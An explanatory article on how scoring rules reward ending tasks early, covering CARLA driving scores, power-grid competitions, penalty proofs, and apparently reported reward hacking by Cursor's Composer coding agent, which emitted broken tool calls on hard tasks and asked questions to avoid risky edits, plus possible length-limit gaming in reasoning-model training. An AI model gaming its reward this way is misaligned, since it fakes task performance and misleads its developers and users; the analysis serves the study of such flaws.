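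CARLA also penalises cars that drive much slower than the traffic around them, which might have discouraged this. But it applies the penalty each time a car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that stops for good before completing the first quarter never receives it.

### When stopping early pays

Suppose a route has n equal stretches, and on each one the car's infractions multiply its score by I. If the car stops after completing a fraction x of the route, it scores

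100 · x · I^(nx).

The slope of this curve has the same sign as 1 + nx ln I, so the score peaks at

x = −1/(n ln I).

If the peak lies beyond x = 1, the car does best to finish. For a route of ten stretches with I = 0.8, which amounts to running one stop sign per stretch, the scores are:

| Part of the route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 12.8 |
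| 45% | 0.37 | 16.5 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 14.7 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 10.7 |

The car scores over 50% more by stopping at 45% of the route than by finishing it. Each stretch adds the same distance, which is a shrinking share of the total, but its infractions always cut the score by 20%. Driving the second stretch doubles the distance, which far outweighs the 20% loss. The fifth raises the distance from 40% to 50%, an increase of a quarter, which the loss exactly cancels. Every later stretch lowers the score.

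At the peak, the infraction factor is 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the values of n and I. Stopping early therefore raises the score of any car whose factor would fall below 0.37 by the end of the route. Two collisions with other vehicles are enough to cause this, because each multiplies the factor by 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Past infractions reduce the score for stopping and the score for continuing in the same proportion, so they don't change the distance at which the score peaks. A program can choose when to stop by measuring only how far it has driven.

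The calculation assumes that infractions accumulate steadily. If vehicle collisions happen at random, some cars get through a long route with few, which raises the average score for continuing. Stopping early then improves the average score only when the expected number of collisions per route exceeds 2.5, instead of about 2. A program that could recognise a dangerous junction ahead would score higher still by stopping just before it.

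### Cars that stopped after a kilometre or two

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out this incentive for their own entry to the 2024 CARLA challenge. Their program, TransFuser++, uses a neural network to predict a path and a speed from camera and laser-scanner data. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal information.

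The infraction coefficient I is the fraction of its score that a car keeps on each kilometre. On a route of 10.295 km, a car should finish if its I is above e^(−1/10.295), or 0.907. Below that threshold, it scores higher by stopping early. TransFuser++ had an estimated I of 0.43, far below the threshold, which put its best stopping point at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km.

That distance, where the score peaks, is −1/ln I kilometres whether the route is 5 km or 50 km long. Stopping early can raise the score only if the route continues past the peak. The same program has nothing to gain from stopping on Bench2Drive, a related test where it scored 84.21, because those routes are only about 150 metres long and end before the peak.

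Since their figures were estimates, Zimmerlin and colleagues set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km in practice. They also compared versions that stopped early, after about a kilometre, with versions that kept driving, on 20 validation routes:

| Driver | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| The same, stopping early | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
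| TransFuser++, test town withheld from training | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| The same, stopping early | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| PDM-Lite | 92.35% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

(Each figure is an average over routes, so the driving score isn't the product of the other two columns.)

Stopping multiplied the score by about 5.3 in the first pair and 3.5 in the second, although the driving was no better. PDM-Lite completed nearly the whole route with an average infraction factor of 0.44, which is above 0.37, so stopping early would not have raised its score. As in the 50-step example, ending the run early helped only a driver that was still bad at the task.

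The researchers, not TransFuser++, optimised the score. They used a formula to find the best distance at which to stop, then wrote the stop into the control code. TransFuser++ learned to copy demonstrations, and its training never used the driving score and so did not reward stopping.

The winning entry in the same challenge also stopped on purpose. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, describe a rule that ended the drive after a set distance, once the steering was nearly straight, so that the car wouldn't stop in the middle of an intersection. They could not calculate the best distance exactly, because the Leaderboard's test routes were secret, so they submitted the car with several different settings:

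| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

The scores appear to peak near 2,100 metres, but the last two settings are practically tied. When Renz and colleagues submitted each of them three times, the averages were 5.9 and 5.83, and the three scores for 2,100 metres ranged from 5.3 to 6.9. The large gap between 1,300 and 2,100 metres is harder to attribute to chance, although they report only one score for the shorter distance. Changing one hand-set number could therefore affect the score as much as a real improvement in driving. For comparison, replacing the car's image network with an older type lowered the score from 6.87 to 2.71.

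Zimmerlin and colleagues also infer that all good entries on the official test used early stopping "either explicitly or implicitly", since none completed more than 18.1% of the average route. Low completion does not fully support this inference, because a car can also stop after a crash. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, examined TransFuser++'s failures and found that collisions made up most of its infractions, and that many blocked cars were stuck because of an earlier collision.

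Under the 2.0 formula, getting stuck could raise a car's score. With I = 0.43 per kilometre, a car that stopped at 1.18 km would score about 4.2 on average. If it stopped there because it had hit another vehicle, the extra factor of 0.6 would reduce this to about 2.5. If it had driven on to the end at the same rate of infractions, it would have scored about 0.02. A reinforcement learning agent trained directly on this score could therefore learn to end its drive with a collision if it hadn't discovered that it could brake instead. The CARLA entries don't show that any agent has learned this.

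### The revised driving score

The organisers acknowledged the problem. CARLA announced that participants had worked out that they could score more by ending the simulation partway than by attempting the full route, and that this went against the spirit of the competition. Version 2.1, in use from March 2025, keeps R × P but changes the infraction factor. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, it is now

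P = 1 / (1 + sum of c for every infraction),

where c is larger for more serious infractions. The new coefficients make a single infraction about as costly as before:

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
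| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The score now adds infraction penalties together. In the ten-stretch example, a car that runs one stop sign per stretch has a penalty total of 2.5x after completing a fraction x of the route, so it scores 100x/(1 + 2.5x). The car does better to finish, which gives 28.6, than to stop at 45%, which gives 21.2.

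This holds for any steady rate of infractions. If the total for the full route is k, the score is 100x/(1 + kx). Its slope, 100/(1 + kx)², is always positive, so the score rises until the route ends at x = 1. CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, but that applies only to the sum inside the formula. The gain from continuing can be very small. A car that hits two vehicles on every stretch has k = 14 and scores 6.25 at the halfway point and 6.67 at the end, so the second half of the route, with ten more collisions, adds less than half a point.

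Stopping early can still raise the expected score when some parts of the route are more dangerous than others. Suppose a car has driven 90% of the route without an infraction, and the last 10% contains a crossing where it might hit a pedestrian. It scores 90 if it stops before the crossing. If it goes on, it scores 100 if it gets through and 50 if it hits someone, so stopping gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 20%. The 2.0 formula gives the same threshold because this would be the car's first infraction. In version 2.1, standing still for 180 seconds still ends the route without an infraction.

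One could defend that stop, since a driver with a one-in-five chance of hitting a pedestrian ought not to proceed. Knox and colleagues made a similar point about refusing to drive in bad weather. But the Leaderboard can't distinguish a car that sensibly stops before a hazard from one that stops only because stopping scores better, and a car stopped in a live traffic lane isn't necessarily safe.

The new formula also weakens the deterrent for a car that has already driven badly. In version 2.0, each pedestrian collision halves the score, however many there have been. In version 2.1, a car that has already hit ten pedestrians loses only about 8% of its score by hitting another, because P goes from 1/11 to 1/12. The deterrent has to weaken in this way to keep the end of the route worth reaching, because if each collision kept taking the same share of the score, the losses would soon outweigh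 the points left to gain by driving further.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, which was to multiply route completion by the infraction coefficient per kilometre:

new score = 100 · x · I.

A car with a steady rate of infractions can't change I by stopping, so its score rises in proportion to the distance it drives. If each stretch in the example is a kilometre long, stopping at 45% gives 36 and finishing gives 80. The score is much more lenient, since a single pedestrian collision on a 10 km route lowers it by only 7%. Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore multiplied every factor by 0.2 in their tests. This reduces the pedestrian factor from 0.5 to 0.1, so the same collision lowers the score by about 21%. They report that cars that stopped after a kilometre then scored much lower than under the original formula. A car could still lower its measured rate by skipping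 an unusually dangerous final stretch.

### A blackout that lasts until the end of the week

In the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, a program controls a simulated electricity grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which the French grid operator RTE helped to organise. Each test scenario covered a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At each step, the program could change how power lines connect at the substations, or pay power stations to produce more or less. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload. The run ends as soon as any customer loses supply.

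Running the grid costs money at every step, for energy lost in the lines and for changes in production. If the costs simply stopped when the run ended, a blackout would save money, just as a robot with a negative reward per step saves by leaving early. The organisers prevented this by adding the cost of the blackout for all the time that remained. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) gives the formula, which comes to

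total cost = operating cost up to the blackout + β × (demand × energy price, summed over every remaining step),

with β greater than 1. The demand is what customers would have used if the grid had stayed up. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, describe the same principle for the 2022 edition, where a failed program paid the current price for all the electricity it had left to supply. The price can be set high as well. The 2020 scoring code in Grid2Op, the software that runs the competitions, takes the price of the most expensive generator.

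In this example with invented numbers, the customers' electricity is worth 100 per step, β is 1.5 and running the grid costs 20 per step. A blackout therefore costs 150 for every remaining step. The last column shows a simpler rule, a single fine of 10,000 for any blackout.

| When the grid fails | Cost, charged for the remaining time | Cost, with a single fine of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 302,400 | 10,000 |
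| After 500 steps | 237,400 | 20,000 |
| After 2,000 steps | 42,400 | 50,000 |
| Never | 40,320 | 40,320 |

With the single penalty, a program scores best by blacking out the whole grid immediately. A penalty of 50,000 would make completing the week score better than an immediate blackout, but it wouldn't be enough for a program that might fail anyway. If a program had a 30% chance of losing the grid near the end of the week, its expected total penalty for trying would be about 55,000, which is 5,000 more than for causing a blackout at the start.

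The charge for the remaining time doesn't have this problem. Each step the program keeps the grid running costs 20 instead of 150, which saves 130 whether or not the grid fails later. Even a program that is certain to fail by step 500 does best by keeping the grid running until then, because its total cost is 237,400, compared with 302,400 if it gives up immediately. Under a single fine of any size, the same program would save 10,000 in operating costs by giving up immediately.

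The argument holds as long as running the grid for a step never costs more than leaving it down for that step, whatever the probability of a blackout. A designer only has to compare the charge with the running cost of a single step, and doesn't have to guess what an agent might save by ending the run early. The factor β and the high price provide a margin. In the example, a program could gain by failing only if running costs exceeded 150 per step, which is one and a half times the value of all the electricity the customers use.

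The organisers could calculate the charge exactly because they had set the whole week's demand in advance. Truncation relies instead on a value estimate, which may be wrong. Outside a simulation, the designer would have to forecast the demand or assume the worst case, as when steps lost to a simulator crash are given the maximum safety cost.

### How the charge affected scores

Marot and colleagues converted each scenario's cost into a score. An immediate blackout gave −100, matching a program that does nothing gave 0, and completing the week gave 80. The last 20 points were for cutting operating costs by a further 20%. A program that exceeded its 30-minute computing limit also received −100, so it couldn't escape a bad result by running out of time.

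Unlike in the CARLA results, agents that lasted longer scored more. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* tested several on the 2022 competition's score, and its results illustrate the pattern:

| Agent | Median survival, in steps | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 229 | 0 |
| Senior | 988 | 37.1 |
| Greedy | 1,014 | 37.9 |
| SeniorFix | 1,026 | 39.4 |

The last three agents in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) scored too close together to rank with confidence, but all three scored far higher than doing nothing. In the CARLA table, by contrast, the version of TransFuser++ that completed 68.53% of the route scored less than a fifth as much as the version that completed 11.47%.

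Marot and colleagues found the conversion too harsh around zero, where an agent could lose up to 20 points by failing only a few steps sooner than a program that does nothing. If doing nothing keeps the grid up for only ten steps, the range from −100 to 0 covers those ten steps, so each is worth about 10 points. Marot and colleagues also report that no agent won any of the 20 points for cheaper operation, so in practice the competition measured survival.

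Participants could train their programs on any reward, so a training reward could have loopholes even if the competition score had none. The Baidu team that won both tracks in 2020 rewarded its program simply for how long it kept the grid running. This reward gives an agent no reason to end the run early, but it ignores operating costs.

### Which endings the charge covers

A charge for the remaining time works only if the code applies it to every early ending that the agent can cause. In the power-grid simulations, the simulator solves equations for the flow of power through the lines after each action. It may fail to find a solution for some combinations of demand and connections, which could end the run early. Marot and colleagues define the end of a run as a loss of supply to customers and do not mention this case. If the code stopped the run without recording a blackout, an agent could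 avoid the charge by choosing connections that the simulator can't solve. Counting an unsolved calculation as a blackout from that step onwards would prevent this.

*Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) describes a version of the power-grid task that ends the run when a customer loses supply and gives one specific reward for that outcome. This is closer to the single fine in the example, so whether an early blackout benefits the agent depends on how that reward compares with the rewards and costs of the remaining steps.

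*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) penalizes the ending itself, so the designer doesn't need to list its possible causes. The controller simulates each possible action for the next ten minutes and gives it an infinite penalty if any simulated step ends the episode. But the controller looks only two steps ahead, and it can't rank the actions if they all end the episode, because they all get the same infinite penalty. A penalty based on the remaining time would still favour the action that keeps the grid running longest.

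The same idea could have repaired the original CARLA score. Suppose the organisers had multiplied the score by 0.8 for every stretch the car didn't drive, as though it had run a stop sign there. In the ten-stretch example, stopping at 45% would then score 4.8 instead of 16.5, and finishing would still score 10.7. The penalty for not driving a stretch has to be at least as severe as the penalty for the infractions the car would have committed there. TransFuser++ kept only 43% of its score per kilometre, so with a factor of 0.5 for each undriven kilometre, it would still score highest by stopping after about 64% of the route.

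## A coding agent that emitted broken tool calls

The power-grid organisers penalised a failed program for all the time it had left to run. By contrast, Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, at first deleted the record when its coding agent emitted a broken tool call, so the agent received no penalty. The agent learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it would probably have got wrong anyway.

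The agent runs on a language model called Composer. In early 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues published *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes two ways Composer had learned to avoid bad rewards while Cursor was training it on the reactions of real users.

### Training on live users

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. These can imitate a computer quite closely, but it is much harder to simulate the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on its everyday use, in cycles of about five hours:

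1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's software converts those responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model, using billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from the recorded sessions.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

Jackson and colleagues report that this improved Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. They also warn that a model trained this way can exploit a flaw at any point between collecting the data and calculating the reward.

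### Broken calls on hard tasks

Composer works by making *tool calls*, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a terminal command. The editor can't carry out a malformed call. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained one, which is understandable because a malformed call looks more like a technical fault than evidence about the quality of the code.

Composer learned to emit a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's code then discarded the example, so Composer received no negative reward. Crashed matches in "Rise of Atlantis" offered a similar way to avoid a penalty, because they recorded no loser. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

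This account comes from Cursor itself, which gives no rate for the broken calls before or after the repair. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate but do not explain how they established this. Hard tasks may also need longer and more complicated calls, which would break more often by accident. Cursor could separate the two explanations by comparing the rate of broken calls on equally hard tasks across successive versions of the model. If the rate climbed while Cursor was discarding the examples and fell after the repair, that would be good evidence that training had caused the behaviour.

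Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice when the agent hasn't done its job. This protection only works if the users' reactions reach the training algorithm. Here the discard rule removed those reactions, so a user's annoyance at a broken call didn't make the next one any less likely.

### Questions in place of edits

In its second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

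Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user accepts it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.6 on average, so asking is better. With these invented rewards, asking is better whenever the chance of acceptance is below 50%.

Some of those questions would be useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had left it alone. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. They don't describe the quirk or the change.

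This exploit is harder to fix than the broken calls because Cursor sometimes wants the agent to ask questions, whereas it never wants broken calls. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 per question would make the agent ask only when the chance of acceptance is below 35%, instead of 50%, and with a penalty of 1 it would never gain by asking. The designer has to decide how cautious the agent should be, and too high a penalty would bring back the over-eager editing that Cursor also wants to avoid.

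### How a discarded example can spread

A discarded example produces no learning signal, so training never directly rewards a broken call. Cursor doesn't explain how broken calls could have become more common anyway. One possible explanation is that when training makes failed attempts less likely, the other responses become more likely, including those the training code discards, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1.

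Suppose the model can either attempt a hard task or emit a broken call. An attempt earns +1 if it succeeds, which happens 20% of the time, and −1 if it fails, so its mean reward is −0.6. At the start, the model attempts the task 90% of the time.

Many training algorithms subtract a *baseline* from each reward and make a response more likely only if the difference is positive. Let p be the probability of an attempt and z the number inside the model that sets it, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If training discards every broken call, the average change in z per update is

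η × p × (1 − p) × (r̄ − b),

where η is the learning rate, r̄ is the mean reward of an attempt and b is the baseline. With η = 1 and no baseline, the first update changes z by −0.054, and the share of broken calls rises from 10% to 10.5%. The drift then speeds up, and after 23 updates the model emits a broken call more than half the time. The result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Value of b | Mean signal for an attempt, r̄ − b | Updates until broken calls exceed 50% |
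|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.6 | 23 |
| Average over all tasks | +0.2 (assumed) | −0.8 | 18 |
| Average of the kept attempts on this task | −0.6 | 0 | No drift on average |

Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. Without a baseline, a broken call counts as 0, which is better than the −0.6 the model can expect from attempting the task. With a baseline averaged over all tasks, a broken call counts as +0.2, the average reward. If the baseline comes from the kept attempts on the same task, a broken call counts as −0.6, so the model gains nothing by making one.

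With either of the first two baselines, broken calls would also be confined to hard tasks, which is the pattern Cursor reported. Without a baseline, an attempt has a positive mean reward on any task where the model succeeds more than half the time, so training makes broken calls rarer on those tasks. With a baseline of +0.2, the same happens on tasks where the model succeeds more than 60% of the time.

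Jackson and colleagues do not say which baseline they used. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running a group of attempts at each problem in Composer's simulated training, which makes a same-task average easy to calculate. A live user normally receives one response to a request, so there would be no other attempts to average. This makes the drift plausible in live training, but it doesn't establish that Composer learned the behaviour this way.

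Cursor's fix works in the example whatever the baseline. If a broken call earns −1, the same as a failed attempt, then attempting the task is better by 0.4, and subtracting the same baseline from both options doesn't change that gap. A smaller penalty might not be enough, since at −0.5 a broken call would still beat an attempt worth −0.6. If the penalty matches the one for failure, a broken call never has the higher expected reward, although the two options tie when the model has no chance of success.

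### When discarding is harmless

Discarding broken runs causes no such problem if training only imitates successes. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) first trained their coding agents to copy runs recorded from stronger models. They discarded runs with invalid tool calls, timeouts or no final submission, then those that failed to solve the task. Because they discarded both broken runs and ordinary failures, a broken run had no advantage over a failure.

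Sun and colleagues then trained the agents by reinforcement learning, keeping runs that ended without a submission but halving their reward. If an agent's code would pass the tests, the agent received 1 for submitting it and 0.5 for stopping without submitting. If the code would fail, the agent received 0 either way. An agent could therefore never get a higher reward by stopping than by submitting the same code.

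An agent that emits a broken tool call can at best avoid a penalty. If it instead submits a program that ends the test process early with a success status, the evaluator may pass it, and the agent also gains unearned reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter auditing evaluator that counts an early ending as a failure.

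### Leaving out answers that run too long

Many developers deliberately discard a much more common kind of example, answers cut off by a length limit. They set the limit to save computing time when they train a language model to reason through mathematics or programming problems. If the model reaches it before giving a final answer, the training code has nothing to check and would normally score the attempt as wrong.

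*DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely copied training method, argues that penalising cut-off answers punishes sound reasoning just for being long. It therefore tests *overlong filtering*, which excludes those answers from the calculation that updates the model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable.

The reasoning is good, but the two-option example suggests a risk that a model unlikely to solve a problem could keep writing until it reached the limit, and the filter would remove the failure. This would be at least as easy as emitting a broken call, since the model only has to avoid finishing.

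The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides the closest evidence of such an effect. It compares three ways of treating cut-off answers when training a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The baseline for each answer's reward was the average reward in a group of 16 answers to the same problem.

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Share of answers cut off | Overall accuracy in training | Accuracy of finished answers |
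|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Kept in the average but excluded from the update | In between | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Excluded from both | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

The Skywork researchers wrote that the last result "appears to be a form of reward hacking". When they tested the three models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which answers rarely reached, all three were equally accurate. The model in the last row was therefore no better at mathematics, even though its finished answers had been more accurate. The researchers decided to score cut-off answers as wrong. In their main training run, this shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with little change in accuracy at the longer limit.

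In the last row of the table, the baseline came only from the kept answers to the same problem. There would be no drift in that case in the two-option example, but there all attempts are alike, whereas real answers differ in length. The Skywork report points out that accuracy on a problem is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. Training that excludes cut-off answers optimizes only the second factor.

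An example with invented numbers shows how this could increase the number of cut-off answers:

| | Short approach | Long approach |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes within the limit | 100% | 40% |
| Correct if it finishes | 50% | 80% |
| Correct overall | 50% | 32% |

If cut-off answers count as wrong, training favours the short approach, which scores 50% against 32% for the long one. If training ignores cut-off answers, the long approach scores 80% against 50% and is favoured instead. The model then runs out of room more often and gets fewer problems right overall, but its finished answers become more accurate. All three changes match the Skywork result, but they could occur even if the prospect of failing never made the model write longer. The result therefore does not show that the model had learned to dodge hard problems as Composer did.

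### Did models run out the limit to avoid failing?

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers of up to 128,000 tokens in *UloRL*. They also found that filtering made answers lengthen rapidly, and they switched to scoring cut-off answers as wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped at shorter limits, where penalties on cut-off answers added a lot of noise. In the final stage of training, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model did better without filtering and gave more concise answers.

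If answers get longer after the penalty for reaching the limit is removed, that is weak evidence that the model had been ending episodes to escape it. The penalty favors short answers, so removing it should lengthen them even if the model tries equally hard on every problem.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports some evidence to the contrary. Filtering lengthened answers at a limit of 20,000 tokens but shortened them at 8,000. The researchers also looked for cut-off answers in which the model had repeated itself without stopping, which would be an easy way to reach the limit. These made up a growing share of the cut-off answers in ordinary training. With filtering, their share fell and stayed low, even though repeating text until the limit no longer carried a penalty. Their total number could still have risen, because the share was of cut-off answers rather than all answers. A model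 could also reach the limit with text that looks like reasoning.

Results for coding agents are mixed too. Their runs can be cut off by a time limit or a maximum number of turns as well as by length. According to *SWE-Master* (2026), an earlier project, DeepSWE, recommended excluding cut-off runs to keep training stable. When *SWE-Master* tried this, reward fell continuously and training eventually collapsed. The paper attributes this to differences in the starting model and training data, and does not report that the agent learned to stall until it was cut off. Cursor tried excluding over-long runs on a small scale for Composer 2, saw no benefit and kept them in training.

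None of these studies reports a model that learned to keep writing until it hit the length limit only on problems it was likely to fail. The Skywork researchers suspected reward hacking, but their published results do not separate hard problems from easy ones. They could test for it by grouping problems by how often the model solved them before training, then comparing the share of cut-off answers in each group with and without filtering. An increase concentrated on the hardest problems would resemble Composer's broken calls much more closely. Hard problems also need longer answers, so the researchers would have to let some cut-off answers continue to see whether the model was still making progress.

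### Discouraging overruns without penalising sound reasoning

To discourage overruns without punishing every long answer equally, *DAPO* then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily from 0 to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, would earn 0.5 instead of 1. An answer that runs past the limit receives the full penalty, and if it also counts as wrong it scores −2, compared with −1 for a short wrong answer. As long as the training algorithm uses that score, the model does worse by running past the limit than by giving a wrong answer early. Adding the penalty raised AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%, but Du and colleagues found that the penalty worked about as well as scoring cut-off answers as wrong.

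*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching for information, gives a cut-off run a negative reward and includes it in the group average, but does not update the model on the run itself. In the two-option example, suppose training treats broken calls this way, with a reward of −1. If the model attempts the task 90% of the time, the average reward over both options is −0.64. An attempt, at −0.6, is 0.04 better than that average, so training makes attempts more likely, which makes broken calls less likely. If broken calls rose to half of all responses, the advantage of attempting would grow to 0.2.

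*Video-o3* (2026), a system that answers questions about long videos, also leaves runs that exceed its turn limit out of the update but counts their rewards in the group average. This should discourage overruns if they receive lower rewards than finished answers. In the Skywork experiment, the same method led to more cut-off answers than scoring them as wrong did, but it avoided the steady rise that occurred when the researchers also left them out of the average.

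## Proofs that a large penalty is enough, and what they assume

Several researchers have proved that a large enough catastrophe penalty makes the best policy a safe one. Their proofs give formulas for the size of the penalty, but they assume that once an agent can no longer avoid failure, it always reaches a failure that the designer penalises. This assumption is false if the agent can end the episode first without a penalty, however large the catastrophe penalty is.

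### How large the penalty must be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) consider a designer who can list the states that count as safety violations but doesn't know which other states lead to them. They call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't a violation itself but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. In their example, a car is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian.

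For the proof, they change the task so that an agent that enters a listed state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, γ the discount factor, and H the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the listed failure. The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one:

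1. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max for H steps and then pays C forever, so its return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min per step, so its return is at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The safe action is therefore better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The algebra is correct, but the paper counts H from the irrecoverable state in its stated assumption and from the action that leads there, one step earlier, in its proof. A designer who counts from the state needs H + 1 in the formula. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this raises the bound from about 0.106 to 0.117. Here H is counted from the action, so the formula needs no change.

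A penalty of 0.106 per step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6, on arrival at the failure. This is much less than 100, the largest discounted return possible with these rewards, which *Trial without Error* used as its reference point. The bound is low because failure comes soon after the decision that causes it. If failure could take 100 steps, the single penalty would have to exceed 173, because it would be discounted over the steps between the decision and the failure.

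### What the bound assumes

The guarantee depends on all of the following:

- The designer's list contains every state that counts as a violation, and the code can recognise them.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Ordinary rewards stay between r_min and r_max, and γ is below 1.
- From an irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches a listed failure within the H-step limit.
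- From a safe state, the agent can continue safely forever.
- After a listed failure, the agent pays C forever and can do nothing to stop it.
- The agent finds the optimal policy for the modified task.

A real agent has to learn how its environment behaves, so Thomas and colleagues prove a second theorem for an agent that plans with a learned model. The model predicts a set of possible next states, which must always include the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's choice is safe.

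Their working algorithm departs from this theorem by averaging over several models, because planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated robots, the algorithm earned similar or better rewards than safety methods without a learned model, while committing a fraction as many violations. A larger C reduced violations further but slowed learning. These results support using penalties, although they fall short of the theorem's zero violations.

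The appendix sketches an extension to stochastic environments that doesn't work as written. It treats an action as dangerous if the probability of eventual failure is at least p, and assumes that a dangerous action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for C then divides by qγᴴ − p, which is negative because, as the appendix also states, q can't exceed p. With rewards from 0 to 1, no positive C satisfies the inequality. The argument works only if there is a gap in risk, with the failure probability of every dangerous action considerably above p.

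### A finite penalty can suffice

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for a single penalty on arrival at failure. Above a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can, and also earns as much as any safe policy could. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory. In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R₁ − R₂)/γ − V] / γᵀ.

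T is the longest time from an irrecoverable state to failure, and R is the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable. R₁ is the highest reward for any step that doesn't keep the agent recoverable, and R₂ is the lowest for a step that does. V is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any recoverable state. If the rewards are the same, failure comes ten steps after the action, and V = 0, the threshold is about 11.6. It exceeds 10.6 because this formula includes a final reward of 1 in the failure state.

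The conditions are much the same as before: rewards must be bounded, actions must have predictable results, the agent must start where failure is avoidable, and the time to failure must have an upper limit. The main proof also assumes that the agent cannot continue after failing. Massiani and colleagues explain that the theorem still holds if it can, but the penalty must then outweigh any reward the agent can earn afterwards. With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, that adds as much as 99 to the threshold.

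The required penalty depends heavily on the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching the target orbit, any failure penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite earns a reward for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite moving too fast to avoid failure can still collect the reward. If the designer instead subtracts reward for high speed and thruster use, the required failure penalty is 136, because staying safe can now mean losing a lot of reward.

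Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for tasks with chance and no discounting. Apart from a floor at the lowest ordinary reward, its size is

(r_max − r_min) × D / K,

where D is the longest expected time to any ending and K measures how much the agent's choices affect the probability of a safe ending. If rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 20 and K is 0.5, the penalty must exceed 40. If the agent has less control and K is 0.1, it must exceed 200. The definition of K needs a restriction that the paper doesn't state. Two different routes that are equally safe would make K zero and the penalty infinite, so the comparison should cover only policies that differ in risk.

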